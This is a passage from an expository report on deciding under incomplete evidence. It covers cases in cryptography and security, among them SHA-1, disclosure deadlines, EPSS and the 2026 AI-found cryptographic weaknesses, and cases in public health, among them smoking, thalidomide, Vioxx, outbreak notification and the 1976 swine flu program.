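Microsoft announced in November 2013 that Windows would reject SHA-1 website certificates from January 2017. In September 2014, Google said that Chrome would show increasingly serious warnings on sites whose SHA-1 certificates were valid into 2017. The warnings gave site owners a reason to act two years before the cutoff.

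New evidence then helped prevent a delay to the timetable. In October 2015, certificate authorities and browser makers were considering a proposal to let authorities issue SHA-1 certificates for another year. That month, Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin broke SHA-1's central component and estimated that a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing, compared with the roughly $700,000 that an Intel researcher had forecast for 2015. The sponsors withdrew the proposal within days.

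Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, warned in December 2015 that keeping to the timetable would cut off more than 37 million people with old devices. Browser makers refused a general exception, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, allowed a few more SHA-1 certificates for card payment terminals. Mozilla also found that WoSign, a certificate authority, had backdated certificates to get around the deadline, and it stopped trusting new ones from that company.

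Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in late January 2017. On 23 February, researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Firefox completed its cutoff the next day, and Microsoft's browsers followed in May. SHA-1 has lasted much longer in other uses. In 2022, NIST set 31 December 2030 as the date for removing it from the remaining US government systems, almost 26 years after the first serious attack.

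Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates a few weeks before anyone demonstrated a SHA-1 collision, while certificate authorities were still using MD5 four years after an MD5 collision was demonstrated. The early evidence against SHA-1 was weaker than that against MD5, but this time browser makers had set a deadline and could enforce it.

### Rules that fix the threshold in advance

Researchers who find a flaw in a product often give its maker a deadline to repair it before they publish. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days and then publishes even if no repair exists. If the maker repairs the flaw in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. The limit is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. CERT/CC's normal deadline is 45 days.

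Without a deadline, the researcher has to convince the company that a flaw deserves attention. A deadline shifts the burden of proof to the company, which has to act or persuade the researcher to wait. Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its standard deadline from 2019 to 2021, and companies fixed 93% of them. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018, although the deadline may not be the only reason.

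A fixed waiting period before publication can't suit every flaw. In January 2015 Google refused Microsoft's request to wait and published a Windows flaw two days before the scheduled fix. Microsoft complained that this put its customers at risk, and Google soon added a 14-day grace period for fixes that were nearly ready. Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, stayed private for about seven months because so many companies had to prepare fixes.

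CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog lists a flaw only after attackers have tried to exploit it. The catalog opened in November 2021 with about 290 flaws and held nearly 1,500 by the end of 2025. Federal agencies usually had two or three weeks to fix a newly listed flaw.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the probability that somebody will exploit each known flaw in the next 30 days, with daily updates. FIRST, the association of security response teams that publishes the scores, compared two rules on about 139,000 flaws in October 2023. One was to fix every flaw with a severity rating of at least 7 out of 10, and the other was to fix every flaw with an EPSS score of at least 10%.

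| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws that it catches | Share of the fixes that were for exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The EPSS rule required about a twentieth of the work, but missed more than a third of the exploited flaws. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a repair and the cost of an attack. EPSS estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited against anybody, so a company has to convert that into the chance that it will be attacked itself. If a flaw has a score of 5% and the company thinks one in twenty such attacks would reach it, its own probability is 0.25%. If an attack would cost the company $1 million, a $1,000 repair is worth making now, because the probability is above the repair's threshold of 0.1%. A repair that costs $10,000 because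 it requires stopping a factory has a threshold of 1%, so it can wait for the next planned stop.

The model learns from past attacks, so it may be slow to recognize a new kind of attacker. It also scores only cataloged flaws, which may not include a weakness in the mathematics of encryption.

### How fast organizations repair flaws

Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days after patches became available to fix half of the flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers typically began mass scanning for such flaws within five days. In 2024, the security ratings company Bitsight found that the median time to fix a flaw was 174 days if it was in the catalog and 621 days if it wasn't. The catalog probably explains some of the difference, but it also contains flaws that organizations would have fixed sooner anyway.

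Meanwhile, attackers got faster. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, estimated that the average time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. An organization that started patching on the day of release and worked at the pace Verizon reported could fix about half its flaws in 63 days, but very few in five. According to the security company VulnCheck, 32% of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2025 were under attack by the day after their disclosure.

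AI is likely to shorten the time further, since a model that can find a flaw can often help to exploit it. In June 2026 intelligence agencies put the timeline for AI-enabled attacks at months, not years, in a joint statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies said organizations had months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of those companies sell security products, so they had an interest in the warning, but the trend they described had begun years earlier.

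Attackers may still ignore most flaws, which was CISA's original reason for waiting. But waiting is riskier when the first attack comes within days instead of weeks. CISA's June 2026 directive is a partial step toward acting sooner, because it no longer ranks repairs by past attacks alone. Organizations may have to take their most exposed systems off the internet until someone can repair them.

### HAWK, July 2026

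HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which may one day break much of today's encryption. It was a candidate for a NIST standard and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview developed with one researcher. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Key strength is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a 128-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break, while a 64-bit key takes about 2⁶⁴, or 18 quintillion times fewer. The model's research took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

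HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com later reported. No production system used HAWK, so nobody had to replace any equipment. In a standards competition, designers must also show that their scheme is secure, and the organizers can choose a rival if an attack weakens it.

Outsiders could also check the result. As the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone with the code could see whether it recovered keys. Anthropic's other finding that day was harder to verify. It was a faster attack on the common cipher AES-128, shortened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven, and it gave users no reason to stop using the full cipher.

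### The warning of December 2026

The next findings were mathematical weaknesses in cryptography already in use, which Anthropic and OpenAI had separately discovered while testing unreleased models. Both companies had told the US government privately, but they have not said when.

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) advised operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. The NSA cited the AI companies' discoveries but named no broken algorithm. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a joint statement the same day saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call for a faster move.

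Governments had already decided to move to post-quantum cryptography, so the findings changed only the timing. A presidential order in June had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems and 2035 for the rest. NIST had approved its own plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on 21 October. On 3 December, NIST said that it would soon issue a faster timetable, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

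On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement and said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and brought forward their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

### Acting on a demonstration that nobody outside can inspect

The 2008 researchers also withheld their method, but they published the forged certificate, so anyone could check that its signature was valid. In December 2026 outsiders had neither the method nor a result to examine, so they studied the official advice for clues.

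Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, gave the most detailed interpretation in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). He noticed that NSA had told operators to look for several algorithms, including most elliptic curves (a common family of encryption methods), but not RSA, an older method. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also noted that NSA now accepted *hybrid* key exchange, which combines an old algorithm with a post-quantum one, after previously advising against it.

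The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because NSA had never approved those algorithms for national security systems under its current rules and might have published much the same list whatever the AI companies had found. The change of position on hybrids is more informative because it departs from NSA's earlier advice, but it suggests urgency without identifying an algorithm. Valsorda's conclusion later got some support from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who heard from a source he considered reliable that one 256-bit curve, P-256, was "broken". He cautioned that cryptographers use that word more loosely than most people do.

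Other readers went further. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's Matthew Prince, who had argued for patience with old devices in 2015. After a briefing, Prince told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, points out that Prince then retreated to recommending NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advice.

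The informed parties' actions may be better evidence than the wording of their warnings. Moving a migration forward by years is expensive, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have little reason to do it for a trivial weakness. Two companies also found problems separately. British officials confirmed the discovery, but the US had briefed them, so their confirmation is not fully independent. Rare warnings usually deserve more weight than frequent ones, and the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that a public warning of this kind from the NSA is "quite rare".

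People have reason to hesitate because NSA once put a backdoor, a hidden weakness, into a random number generator (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). Cryptographers therefore suspected that the unexplained numbers behind NIST's elliptic curves hid another backdoor. In October 2026 Anthropic's researchers worked out that NSA engineers had produced those numbers innocently, with an ordinary random number generator that used the time as its starting value (Robinson, 2026, *A Good Day for Cryptography*). The suspicion had been reasonable, and it lasted about 25 years because nobody could check how the numbers were made.

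An organization can still make a good decision without knowing which algorithm is weak. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for the timing. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years needed to change systems, and z the years until somebody can break the old encryption. If

x + y > z

some secrets will come out too early, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose a hospital must protect records for 30 years, a shop must protect orders for one, and each needs four years to migrate. If the encryption will last ten years, the hospital is already late and the shop has time to spare. If a discovery cuts the ten years to four, the shop is late as well, unless it can migrate within three.

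This is also why waiting for evidence of exploitation works badly here. Victims can't tell when someone copies their encrypted traffic, and no later repair can take the copy back. But the urgency differs between organizations. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), computer scientist Steve Bellovin points out that NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while he doesn't much mind who reads his shopping history 75 years from now.

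Moving too fast is also dangerous. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration could take down important systems, and compares it to making the year 2000 repairs without the years of planning and testing. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because the new algorithms are relatively young. HAWK shows that this worry is reasonable, though it was only a candidate and the finished standards have had more scrutiny.

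Organizations can handle much of this uncertainty by responding in stages. A list of where each algorithm is used helps whichever one is weak, and Microsoft's forgotten licensing service shows what can happen without one. Hybrid key exchange comes next for data that must stay secret, since it is designed to stay secure as long as either of its two algorithms does. Replacing signatures takes longer, because a system stays exposed until it stops accepting the old ones. New hardware needs early attention, since NSA warns that some devices can never change the algorithm that checks their built-in software. Buying equipment that can switch algorithms also protects against the next discovery, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats that flexibility as the real measure of readiness.

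The companies could also provide more evidence without revealing the method. Outsiders could publish a test key that protects nothing and ask the companies to break it, or a weakened version if the full attack is too expensive. The companies mention no such test in their statement. A successful test would show adversaries where to look, though Valsorda's guess has already given them a place to start. The companies could also let independent experts inspect the work and report on it. Anthropic did this in November with separate research on post-quantum algorithms, and the experts judged that the research did not threaten cryptography in use. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers about the December findings and let them speak publicly. He notes that, according to a 6 December Reuters report, NSA instead shut down the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed rules that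 would give it a "first look" at future findings.

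## How has public health decided when to act on incomplete evidence?

Anyone with the code could check the attack on HAWK in a few hours. A suspected cause of cancer is much harder to test, because the disease takes decades to appear and researchers cannot ethically assign volunteers to smoke. Public health officials have often had to decide what to do while the cause was still in dispute.

### Smoking and the demand for proof

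Lung cancer was rare in most rich countries in 1900, but by mid-century it was killing large numbers of men. Many doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis or car exhaust. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, two German-language studies in 1939 and 1943 had already found that most lung cancer patients smoked cigarettes, but few English-speaking researchers cited them until much later, partly because of the war.

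In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a *case-control study*, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. They interviewed 709 lung cancer patients in British hospitals and 709 with other illnesses. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. The odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with cancer. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported a similar pattern in American hospitals the same year.

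In *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, Korteweg (1956) argued that mathematical proof would never be possible and set two conditions for acting against smoking: strong indications that it was an important cause of lung cancer, and a very low probability that something else was the main cause. Korteweg thought the indications were already very strong, and that each failed attempt to disprove smoking's role made another explanation less likely.

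The best-known alternative explanation for the link between smoking and lung cancer came from R. A. Fisher, the most eminent statistician of the time and a consultant to the tobacco industry. He suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. If so, quitting would not protect anyone.

Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered him in 1959 with some simple algebra. Suppose smoking is harmless and a hidden factor does all the damage. A share p₁ of smokers have the factor, and so do a smaller share p₀ of nonsmokers. It raises a person's risk of lung cancer from r₀ to r₁. The risk for smokers divided by the risk for nonsmokers is then

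(p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀) / (p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀)

This ratio is highest, at p₁/p₀, when people without the factor never get the disease (r₀ = 0). A hidden factor can therefore explain a ninefold difference in risk only if it is at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. It must also multiply the risk by at least nine, because the average risk in each group lies between r₀ and r₁.

These conditions are hard to meet. A factor that is three times as common among smokers and triples the risk could produce at most a 1.8-fold difference, not a ninefold one. *The impossible confounder*, a paper on COVID-19 vaccines, uses a looser test that this factor would pass, because the two numbers only have to multiply to nine.

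Cornfield's argument changed the dispute without proving that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who blamed a gene now had to identify one at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and nobody could.

When the US Surgeon General's committee reported on smoking in January 1964, it had seven cohort studies, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. Such studies record people's habits first and then track who dies. Together they put smokers' death rate from lung cancer at 10.8 times that of nonsmokers. By Cornfield's reasoning, a gene could explain this only if fewer than one nonsmoker in ten carried it, even if every smoker did. The committee dismissed two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among tobacco workers. Those studies compared the workers with the general public, which includes people too ill to work, and did not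 record which workers smoked.

The committee separately judged the hazard serious enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action" but didn't say what the action should be. Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs from 1966 and banned broadcast advertising from 1971.

Cigarette companies had been asking for more proof since January 1954, when they published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories and companies, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed that smoking caused lung cancer. The companies kept calling the question open for decades. The line "Doubt is our product" appears in a 1969 internal memo from Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker.

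Asking for more research is reasonable when the result could change the decision. The tobacco companies never said what result would satisfy them, so no study could end the argument. They also didn't distinguish between actions that required different amounts of evidence. In 1950 it was fair to doubt that two new studies justified banning something that tens of millions of people enjoyed. But a printed warning costs very little, and if smoking had turned out to be safe, a smoker who heeded the warning would have lost only the pleasure of smoking. A warning therefore required far less evidence than a ban, and there was probably enough by the mid-1950s, a decade before the first label.

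### Thalidomide and the burden of proof

Because cigarettes were already on sale, the evidence had to come from anyone who wanted to restrict them, while for a new medicine in the United States it had to come from the company.

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the agency the month before. A 1938 law required the company to show that the drug was safe, but it also allowed the company to start selling after 60 days if the FDA had not objected.

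Kelsey found the safety data inadequate and declared the application incomplete. The 60 days began again each time the company resubmitted it. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. By May she was asking the company for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide caused birth defects. The first public warnings came in November 1961, when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug, and Richardson-Merrell dropped its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, some of them born to women who had taken samples the company had given doctors in loosely controlled trials.

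If Kelsey had been required to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, she would have had little evidence beyond some reports of numb fingers and toes. Because the company had to prove that the drug was safe, she could withhold approval over a gap in its evidence. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval of drugs that the FDA had not ruled on in time. It also required companies to show that their drugs worked.

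This arrangement worked well for thalidomide partly because a sedative is easier to do without than a drug that saves lives.

### Vioxx: a warning after approval

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. After that, anyone who thought the drug was dangerous had, in practice, to prove it. The FDA could negotiate with Merck or try to withdraw approval, but it had no general power to order new safety trials or new warnings for a drug already on sale until Congress changed the law in 2007.

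Merck developed Vioxx to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. Its VIGOR trial tested this on 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, who took either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. Results came in March 2000. The worst stomach complications, such as severe bleeding, occurred in 16 patients on Vioxx and 37 on naproxen. But 45 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a clot, compared with 19 on naproxen. By the FDA's figures, heart attacks were five times as common on Vioxx.

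The VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen but had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck thought naproxen was preventing them, because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does. That was biologically plausible, but if Vioxx were harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to produce a fivefold difference. In PBS's interview *Merck CEO Ray Gilmartin*, the interviewer pointed out that the FDA said it had always been skeptical of this explanation and had once written to Merck to stop its sales staff from using it.

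For a patient choosing between Vioxx and naproxen, it hardly mattered which explanation was right, because people had more heart attacks on Vioxx either way. In VIGOR, 21 fewer people had a severe stomach complication on Vioxx than on naproxen, but 26 more had a clot. That might still be a good trade for someone with a history of bleeding ulcers and a healthy heart, but not for most people with heart disease. The cause mattered more for comparing Vioxx with other painkillers or with no drug.

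### When was the evidence against Vioxx strong enough?

In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), Peter Jüni and colleagues at the University of Berne tried to determine when the evidence became sufficient. They used a *cumulative meta-analysis*, which pools all the trials available at a given date and recalculates the result whenever a new one arrives. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug did not affect the risk.

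| Evidence available | Patients | Heart attacks, all groups | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 1997 | 523 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Just before VIGOR | 5,193 | 16 | 0.86 |
| With VIGOR, 2000 | 13,269 | 40 | 0.07 |
| With the next trial, 2000 | 14,247 | 44 | 0.03 |
| End of 2000 | 20,742 | 52 | 0.01 |
| End of 2001 | 21,432 | 64 | 0.007 |

By the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had 2.30 times the heart attack risk of patients in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Another year of data made the estimate slightly more precise but barely changed it, to 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02). Jüni and colleagues concluded that the risk was evident from 2000 and that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier.

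Merck replied that it had acted as soon as it knew. In February 2000 it had begun APPROVe, a trial that tested Vioxx against a placebo for preventing growths in the colon. Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive, told CNN (2004) that a higher risk than with placebo was first confirmed on 23 September 2004, when he learned that the trial's safety board wanted to stop the trial. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September. In the final analysis of APPROVe, 59 patients on Vioxx and 34 on placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or a death of the kinds the researchers were counting.

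Andreas Moan of Merck's Norwegian company gave a fuller defense in *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* ("Could Vioxx have been withdrawn earlier?", 2005). Moan said that Merck had published the VIGOR results promptly and that Jüni's team had pooled data that could not properly be combined. He also quoted Sweden's medicines regulator, which had reviewed the same evidence and found no controlled data from before APPROVe suggesting that Vioxx and placebo differed in heart attack risk.

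The Swedish regulator's point is weaker than it sounds. In the trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo, the relative risk was 1.04, but there were so few heart attacks that the confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12. Merck was treating these trials as evidence that Vioxx did not raise the risk, although they were too small to rule out a tripling of it.

Jüni's date is also open to criticism. VIGOR supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks pooled by the end of 2000, and there was no sign of a difference before VIGOR, so the early result depends heavily on one trial with one comparison drug. To rule out the naproxen explanation, Jüni and colleagues pooled 11 observational studies and found that naproxen prevented about 14% of heart attacks, far short of 80%. But ten of those studies appeared in 2002 or later, so Merck and the FDA could not have used them in 2000.

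Repeating the calculation after every trial also makes a false alarm more likely. Someone who tests a harmless drug at ten evenly spaced points, and declares it harmful the first time the p-value falls below 0.05, will be wrong about 19% of the time. Wald's sequential test avoids this by setting its boundaries to account for repeated checks. For Vioxx, the p-value continued to fall, reaching 0.007, which is harder to explain by repeated checking.

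Joseph Ross and colleagues later had data that outsiders could not see at the time, and in 2009 they pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx. According to HealthDay's *Rofecoxib Cardiovascular Risk Apparent in Late 2000*, the data available by December 2000 showed an estimated rate of clots or death 118% higher on Vioxx than on placebo. The estimated increase was 35% by June 2001 and 43% by September 2004. The first figure was clearly unreliable, but the later estimates still showed a higher rate on Vioxx. Merck said that the analysis "used unreliable methods and reached incorrect conclusions", as ABC News' *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall* reported.

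Patient records might not have settled sooner whether Vioxx was linked to heart attacks. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* finds a strong link in European records from the third quarter of 2000. But *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* finds no statistically significant link with heart attacks and similar events in British records until the drug had been on sale for three years.

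At the end of 2000, the evidence strongly supported steps short of withdrawing Vioxx, though withdrawal itself was debatable. Merck could have put a prominent warning on the label, advised people with heart disease to take something else, and begun a trial designed to measure heart risk. The label did not include the VIGOR heart data until April 2002. The cardiologist Eric Topol and his colleagues called for a dedicated trial in August 2001. Topol said in an October 2004 commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported by CNN, that such a trial should have enrolled people who already had heart disease, because the harm would have shown up soonest in them.

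In one American insurance program, more than 40% of Vioxx users had a history of heart or circulatory disease. Jüni and colleagues estimated that the drug would cause one heart attack for every 70 people in the program who took it for a year, compared with one for every 556 among patients like those in the trials.

Merck investigated the risk from Vioxx but did very little to limit it while waiting for results. The drug brought in $2.5 billion in 2003. FDA researchers later estimated that Vioxx had caused more than 27,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States between 1999 and 2003 that patients would have avoided on a rival drug, celecoxib.

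### Four questions for an outbreak

An outbreak can double in size within weeks, so officials can't wait four years for a trial. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all the world's states, set a much lower standard of evidence for the first step. When officials learn of an unusual health event, they work through four questions in Annex 2 of the regulations:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
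2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international trade or travel?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. *Global Public Health Security* lists four diseases for which a single case requires notification: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza.

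None of the checklist's questions is about the cause of the illness, so officials can report an event before they agree on what caused it. A hospital treating ten previously healthy young adults for severe, unexplained pneumonia can answer yes to the first two questions before any laboratory has found a virus. With smoking and Vioxx, by contrast, the argument about cause delayed even modest measures.

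*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* finds that the regulations' reporting criteria catch most important events but also flag many unimportant ones, because words such as "serious" and "unusual" are so broad. It still recommends putting sensitivity first, since missing a dangerous outbreak would be much worse than reading an unnecessary report. That makes sense for a notification, which takes officials a few hours, but would make less sense for an expensive response, as the United States learned from its 1976 swine flu program.

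A notification may be expensive for the country that makes it, though. South African scientists announced the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had barred travelers from southern Africa. South Africa lost tourists after giving a warning that benefited the rest of the world. A government in that position has a reason to assess slowly, and the 24-hour deadline for notification starts only when the assessment is finished.

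### From notification to emergency

The checklist determines only whether a state must notify WHO. WHO's director-general then decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, normally after an expert committee has met. Such an emergency is legally defined, but there is no scoring rule for deciding whether to declare one.

| | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
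| Early official signal | 10 March 2014: local health services alert Guinea's health ministry | 30 December 2019: Wuhan's health commission warns hospitals of unexplained pneumonia |
| State informs WHO | 23 March 2014 | 3 January 2020, after WHO asks |
| Emergency declared | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 |
| Days from informing WHO to declaration | 138 | 27 |
| Reported cases at declaration | 1,711 | 7,818 |

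Ebola began spreading in Guinea around December 2013, roughly three months before the health ministry heard about it. But most of the delay in declaring an emergency came after WHO had been informed. By the time WHO declared one, Ebola had killed 932 people in four countries, and the outbreak eventually killed more than 11,000.

In 2015, an independent panel that reviewed WHO's response called the delay unjustifiable. It blamed WHO's leaders for not heeding warnings from their own staff and from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, which was treating patients in the region. It also blamed governments that had never built the disease surveillance the regulations required, and countries that banned travel against WHO's advice. Such bans discourage other countries from reporting outbreaks. Because WHO had no formal step between ordinary monitoring and a full emergency, the panel proposed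 an intermediate alert.

WHO moved faster on COVID-19, but the panel that reviewed its response in 2021 still thought it was too slow. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. The panel thought WHO could have declared one at that meeting, a week earlier than it did. The panel was more critical of governments. Many ignored the declaration and spent February, which the panel called a lost month, waiting to see whether the virus would reach them.

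WHO's members agreed in June 2024 to amend the regulations, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. They kept the duty to notify within 24 hours and added a new level, the *pandemic emergency*, for a disease that is spreading widely and overwhelming health systems, or is at high risk of doing so. Because the definition includes high risk, WHO doesn't have to wait for the damage to happen. But the new level is above the existing emergency, while the 2015 panel had asked for one below it, where the evidence is weakest and a modest response would be easiest to justify.

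After four health workers died within four days in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, a laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, a cause of Ebola disease, on 15 May 2026. WHO declared an emergency on 17 May. It was the first time a director-general had done so before convening the expert committee, as Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said in a WHO briefing (2026) three days later.

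The declaration came two days after laboratory confirmation, compared with four and a half months in 2014. Yet by 16 May there were already 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to ECDC's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). By 17 November WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. A slow start can't explain all of these, because the licensed Ebola vaccine targets a different species of the virus and health workers were operating in a conflict zone. But the four questions can't help until somebody notices an event to assess, and in late August WHO was still warning in *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) that delays in recognizing cases made further spread more likely.

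## When was acting early the mistake?

In 1976 the US government acted early, setting out to vaccinate the whole country against a flu pandemic that never came. This case is a reason not to conclude from the slow responses to Vioxx, Ebola and the DC-10's cargo door that organizations should simply act sooner.

### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 flu spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died after an overnight hike. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of the cases, including the fatal one. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Few people under 50 would have any immunity to the Fort Dix virus. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it, so it was passing from person to person. But searches in the rest of New Jersey,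 at other army camps and abroad found no second outbreak.

CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March 1976. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in eggs and had just finished the next season's supply, so anyone who wanted a swine flu vaccine by the autumn had to order it within about two weeks. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the next health secretary, reports that most of those at the meeting privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none of them gave a number out loud.

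The uncertainty then disappeared as the advice moved up through the government. David Sencer, CDC's director, wrote of a "strong possibility" in a memo on 13 March. Two days later David Mathews, the health secretary, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Mathews later explained that any probability above zero was enough, because no politician could tell voters afterwards that the odds had seemed too low to act on. On 24 March President Ford asked a room of scientists for objections, heard none, and announced a $135 million program to vaccinate everyone.

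The spending was easier to defend than Mathews's reasoning. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* puts the economic cost of the 1957 pandemic at $7 billion and that of the 1968 pandemic at $3.9 billion. If the program would have prevented half of such a loss, the spending was justified when the chance of a pandemic was above about 4% for one like 1957's, or 7% for one like 1968's. Both figures fall inside the advisers' range, so a sensible official could have decided either way on money alone.

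Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. The deaths were probably a coincidence. As a CDC official pointed out, 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a shot.

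Later evidence gave the next warning more support. In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis, after a swine flu shot. CDC asked neurologists in eleven states about their cases and found signs that the syndrome was more common among vaccinated people. The government suspended the program on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. A national count, *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979), found 1,098 cases that season, 532 of them in recently vaccinated people. Some of those people would have developed the syndrome anyway. CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* cites a 2003 review that put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly 400 extra cases.

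That would have been well worth it to stop a pandemic. But all autumn, investigators found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

### Making the vaccine and using it

Only the vaccine order had a two-week deadline. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer should have separated the order from the decision to start injecting people. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked on 10 March at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered him or invited him to the White House meeting. The chapter suggests that Sencer could have set a trigger in advance, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

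Storing the vaccine would have saved little money, since $100 million of the $134 million in Sencer's budget was for the vaccine. The main benefit would have been to spare several hundred people a paralyzing illness. Alexander didn't know about that danger, but he thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies.

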